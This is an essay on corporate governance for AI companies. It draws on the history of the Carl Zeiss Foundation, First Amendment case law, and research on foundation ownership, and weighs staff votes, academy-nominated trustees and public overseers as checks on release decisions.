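In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and that August the United States dropped the atomic bomb. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer science towards useful results, so nobody should try. The story is also a reason not to let discoverers decide how their discoveries are used, since they may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing the uses.

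Academic freedom protects the search for knowledge and the right to publish it. If a professor's theory is wrong, other scientists lose time, but if an AI company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, it harms patients who had no vote in the company. Researchers at the company therefore have a strong claim to decide what to investigate and to report what they find, but a much weaker claim to decide alone what the company may sell.

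Training a powerful model is research, but it also creates the dangerous thing, so the two cannot be cleanly separated. Universities have faced this problem with engineered genes. American institutions that take federal money for research on them must have a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. The committee can refuse to approve experiments that researchers propose. An AI company could copy this arrangement for its riskiest training runs with little change, provided that the outside members did not depend on its chief executive for their seats.

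### How far free-speech law shields company research

American law may draw a similar line between ideas and products. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, and they set out to help lawmakers restrict it. They still expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities, and probably at companies too, though perhaps less strongly.

Their main precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. Export law required him to get a licence before sharing it. Federal courts in California sided with him in the 1990s because he used the code to communicate ideas, though their rulings do not bind courts elsewhere. By this reasoning, the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss probably count as speech, but a model's weights, the numbers that the computer adjusts during training, probably do not, because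 they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas.

To forbid the publication of research, the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

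A licence for releasing models would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than a licence for publishing research papers, even if a court treated models as speech. Mark and Scher think the licensing law would need to set clear standards, require a prompt decision, let the company go to court and make the government justify a refusal. The First Amendment would therefore probably protect an AI company's research papers much better than its products.

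Researchers cannot use this protection against their own employer, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. If a company forbids its staff to publish, or drops a subject at an official's request, the staff have no free-speech claim against it. When the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, the choice was up to the companies' managers.

### Why votes are costly

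Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, explained in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why few large companies give their workers control. A company could be owned by its investors, workers, suppliers or customers. Owners have a right to the profits and a right to vote, but voting has costs. Members spend time informing themselves and arguing, a majority may choose what suits it at the expense of everyone else, and members may form alliances to divide the gains. These costs are higher when members want different things.

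Hansmann's theory fits the companies that workers do own. Partners in a law firm have similar training, do similar work and often earn similar amounts, so they can agree on most decisions, whereas an airline's pilots and mechanics disagree about whose pay should rise. Nearly all investors want their shares to rise in value, which makes them relatively easy to organise as voters.

Suppose an AI company, Northlight, has 600 people in sales and products, 250 in engineering and 150 in safety research, and management proposes delaying a model for three months. If every employee has one vote, the sales and product staff can decide the matter alone, and their bonuses may depend on the release. If only the safety researchers vote, their interests are much more alike, but 150 people decide for a thousand. This problem is smaller in universities because they have no profit to distribute. They also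 weight votes according to the matter being decided, as Germany's 1973 ruling requires.

Hansmann's theory is less useful for deciding who should control a dangerous technology. He counts the costs to people who deal with a company, such as its investors and workers, but leaves out people harmed by a product they never bought, unless the law makes the company pay them. Investors are efficient voters because they share an interest in profit, and that interest is also the reason to worry about leaving them in charge of safety.

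### The Carl Zeiss Foundation: rights without votes

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and part-owner of the Zeiss optical works in Jena, built a company that no private owner could control. He first wanted to give his shares to the University of Jena, but the plan failed for legal reasons. In 1889 he set up a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, which took over the company in 1891 and became sole owner of the glassmaker Schott in 1919. The legal scholar Eduard Rosenthal, who twice headed the university, helped him draft the foundation's rules, according to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Prof. Dr. Eduard Rosenthal* (2026).

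Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute* explains that the full rules of 1896 ran to 122 paragraphs and that every employee received a copy. *Carl Zeiss Stiftung*, a partial transcription of a 1945 Allied report on the company, includes many of them, along with a 1930 lecture by its head of personnel:

- Nobody, including the directors, could earn more than ten times the average income of workers over 25 with more than three years' service.
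- The company could not reduce a weekly wage once it had paid it.
- Employees who became unfit for work after five years could claim a pension of half their wage, and the share rose with longer service.
- Once the reserves were full, half of the remaining surplus went to the University of Jena, averaged over three years.

By 1904 the university was receiving more from the foundation than from the state. ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019) notes that employees could enforce their rights in court, but Abbe gave them little power over the company. They could not choose their managers, and a workers' committee could advise the managers but not overrule them.

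His pay cap would remove much of the conflict of interest at an AI company. If experienced staff at Northlight earned $400,000 on average, nobody could earn more than $4 million a year. The foundation would own all the shares, so staff would have none. A vote like the one OpenAI's staff in effect held in 2023 would then be much better evidence of what staff believed. But competitors without a cap would probably hire many of the best researchers, so a company could hardly adopt the rule alone.

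### What the state did to Abbe's foundation

Abbe put the foundation under the supervision of the government department responsible for the University of Jena. He also required the foundation to stay neutral towards political and religious parties in its work outside the companies. As long as the government respected the statute, the department could check the managers.

After the Nazis took power in 1933, Julius Dietz, a committed party member, became the foundation's commissioner. According to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the regime changed the statute against the founder's wishes and abolished the rule that employees' descent, religion or party should not count against them. The neutrality clause was removed in 1935. Company managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, resisted, and the dispute led to a lawsuit against the interior minister of Thuringia, the state that includes Jena. Because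 Abbe had placed the foundation under a ministry, the Nazis could take control without buying the company or winning over its staff.

American troops occupied Jena in 1945. When they left in June, they took 122 key employees and important documents to the west, where the employees soon began building a new optical factory. In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Zeiss works in Jena. David, in *The Carl Zeiss Stiftung (Foundation) is Firmly Established*, stresses that there was no compensation and likens what remained to a shipwreck. The foundation gained a new legal seat in western Germany in 1949.

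No clause in the statute could have stopped the expropriation. Zeiss survived in the west because another army had already moved people there who knew how to do the work. An AI company might hope for similar safety by keeping staff and copies of its models in several countries, but its own government could use export controls to prevent that.

### The rules since the 2004 reform

After German reunification, the foundation brought the main eastern and western businesses back together. It was still running two large companies directly, and each was liable for the other's debts. In 1996 it widened its governing board to include the president of the Max Planck Society, among others, but this did not solve the problem. Employee representatives disagreed about how far the statute could change, and the dispute went to a court in Stuttgart. The court held that the foundation could adapt the statute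 to new conditions, within the limits the statute itself set. In 2004 Zeiss and Schott became separate companies with the foundation as their only shareholder.

The current statutes of the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) divide the state's former power. The science ministers of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia head the foundation and must normally agree. They decide which research to fund, but a three-member Shareholder Council votes the foundation's shares. The council's chair also sits on the supervisory boards of the foundation's two companies, and these boards appoint and dismiss the managers.

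The two ministers appoint the council for five-year terms, but an association of companies that supports German science proposes one member and the national chambers of commerce propose another. The ministers can reject a proposal or dismiss a member only for an important reason. If they disagree on a decision, either can eventually ask the council to settle it, except on changes to the statute and a few other matters.

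There is a limit on how much Zeiss pays the foundation for research. If the company earned €1 billion in a year and had a strong balance sheet, the foundation would receive between €50 million and €140 million, and the company would keep the rest. A minister who wanted more money for universities could not simply take it from the company.

The most useful rule for an AI company limits changes to the statute. The ministers may change it only if new conditions have made a provision impossible, unworkable or plainly contrary to the founder's intentions. Any employee, with or without shares, has twelve months to ask a court to set the change aside. If Google had bound itself this way in 2018, one engineer could have made it justify dropping its weapons pledge in 2025.

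The ban on outside shareholders would be far harder to copy. The foundation may sell shares in Zeiss or Schott only to save that company, though the companies may sell shares in their subsidiaries. Zeiss could grow under this rule because it earned enough to pay for its own expansion. Anthropic has paid for much of its growth by selling shares to outside investors, which a similar rule would have forbidden. Zeiss has also dropped its pay cap, and the current statutes require only that executives' pay be reasonable in relation to their work and the company's position.

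### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations also control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the German engineering company Bosch. Standard theory predicts that such companies will do badly, because no owner gets rich by supervising them well. McDonnell and Rozenshtein found that these companies mostly perform as well as their competitors. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies also replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer.

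These results may make the model look better than it is. Founders usually give away companies that are already successful, and researchers cannot compare them with the same companies under other owners. Low debt and infrequent changes of management suit a brewer better than a company that needs billions of dollars for computing power every few months. Survival is also an odd measure of success for an AI company whose mission might one day require it to stop.

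In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations and found that the companies did better where the foundation kept more distance from the business, for example by having different people on the two boards. Distance seems to help a foundation's directors judge the company as an owner would. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the finding counts against the present arrangement.

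Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act forcefully. The company's foundation holds about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the shares. In October 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the foundation's leaders demanded faster and wider changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and the six other independent directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, also became chair of its board. The foundation acted to restore growth, which the other shareholders also wanted, so the episode is weak evidence that a foundation would act as firmly to slow a profitable company down.

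At Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the company but has no votes, while a trust with almost no financial stake holds about 93% of the votes. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, holds both the power to halt a release and a stake that grows with the company. If OpenAI were set up like Bosch, the people who could stop a release would not be giving up their own charity's income by doing so.

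### Directors elected by staff

In Germany, companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, though shareholders can win a tied vote through the chair. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which argues for more democratic AI companies, recommends a similar voice for their workers. It cites research linking the German model to higher investment. At an AI company, more investment would mean more computing power and larger models, so the research is not evidence that staff directors would make the company more cautious.

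The strongest reason to have elected directors is that a chief executive could not choose all of their own supervisors. Elected directors would also hear from colleagues about problems that managers might prefer to keep from the board. Under the reasoning of Germany's 2014 Hannover ruling, researchers would also need a way to remove these directors.

Staff-elected directors guard against board capture by a founder or a small group of investors, but they create a risk of capture by employees who would profit from an early release, or by managers who hire and promote the voters. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that staff may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money. A secret ballot with one vote per researcher would help, as would requiring candidates to sell their shares before taking office. A government could still pressure individual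 directors, for example through visas or security clearances.

When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees stock with ten times the votes of ordinary shares, rather than seats on the board. The Collective Intelligence Project expected employees to gain control of the board over time. But founders who still work for a company are employees too, and they usually own far more stock than most other staff, so this arrangement can increase a founder's control while appearing to empower the staff.

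### Votes on named questions

A company could keep its ordinary board and let researchers vote on a short list of decisions. At Northlight, the list might include weakening the published safety policy, dismissing the head of safety research and dropping a line of research at a government's request. The costs of collective decision-making that Hansmann describes would be lower because people who disagree about pay or products may still agree that a safety promise should stand. Anthropic's Class E votes already cover a few protected matters, but those votes depend on how much stock employees have pledged to charity.

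These votes should only be able to block changes. If 201 of 400 researchers can veto a weaker safety policy, a mistaken veto at worst leaves the old policy in place. If the same 201 could order a release, a mistake could harm people outside the company.

Staff vetoes make it harder for a captured board to abandon its promises quietly. They also give managers a reason to refuse an improper request from an official, since they could not grant it without asking the staff. But a group of researchers could capture the veto and use it to protect their own projects. A board could also avoid a vote by calling a release a "limited preview", so someone other than the board must decide which decisions require a vote.

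Secrecy is another obstacle. If 400 people must know about a weakness in common encryption before they can vote on the research, one of them may leak it. Northlight could let the researchers elect a panel of seven who are allowed to see sensitive material. Managers or officials might pressure such a small panel, so its members would need short terms and protection from dismissal.

### Trustees nominated by scholarly bodies

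Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Scientific academies or learned societies could nominate some of those successors instead, but they would need a real right to choose. Hungary's academies could only suggest names to the minister. Zeiss's rule is stronger because ministers must give an important reason for rejecting an outside nominee.

If Northlight had five trustees, it might let three academies in different countries appoint one each and let the trustees choose the other two. The chief executive could then place friends in at most two seats, and a government that controlled one academy would gain only one seat. The academies' appointees could also supply the knowledge of AI safety that most of Anthropic's trustees lacked in 2026.

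This design guards against a founder's friends slowly filling a self-perpetuating body. But it can allow state capture through the nominators, because governments fund many academies and can threaten universities, as happened to Columbia and Harvard. AI companies also fund university research, so nominators might hesitate to choose a severe critic. If foreign academies could choose trustees of an American company, officials might treat that influence as another security risk.

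Universities do not always protect their own scholars either. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a leading centre for research on AI risk, which the university closed in 2024 although it still had funding. He proposes a separate research institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, funded by an endowment that the donor cannot take back. The endowment would need to be $300 million if the institute spent 4% of it each year. Such an institute could study the companies freely without access to their secrets, but without that access it could not tell whether a particular model was safe to release.

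Wallsten also argues that founders influence an institution most when they create it. A company that wants independent trustees should therefore let the outside bodies nominate people for the first board, before the founders' choices have shaped how the board works.

### Overseers chosen by the public

Neither staff nor scholars can claim to speak for the people a product may harm. Elected officials could represent voters, as two attorneys general do at OpenAI, and so could people chosen by lot. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests councils of citizens, citing a permanent one in Belgium, and says a council might hold a seat on a company's board. Founders and ministers would struggle to fill such a council with friends because they could not predict who would serve. But its members would depend heavily on whoever briefed them, so a company or government that controlled the briefings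 could steer the council without choosing its members.

Another possibility is a golden share, which carries the power to veto certain decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes giving one to an outside organisation that would act as an emergency brake if the company broke its core commitments. A government can use a golden share for other purposes. In 2025 the US government obtained one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese firm, which let it veto decisions such as closing plants. Within months, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had used it to stop the company from winding down work at a mill in Illinois. The intervention may have saved jobs, but it had little to do with the national security concerns behind the original review of the sale.

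Publicly chosen overseers guard against board capture better than any insider can, but they also give the state a more direct route to control. The best available answer is to divide the power, as the Zeiss statutes do. A party that wanted to control Zeiss today would have to win the science ministries in two states, wait for seats on the Shareholder Council to fall vacant and find good reasons to reject outside nominees. An AI company could let officials from several states, governed by different parties, each nominate one overseer. The overseers could have the right to see safety evidence and to delay a release for a fixed period, but no say over research topics, staff or customers.
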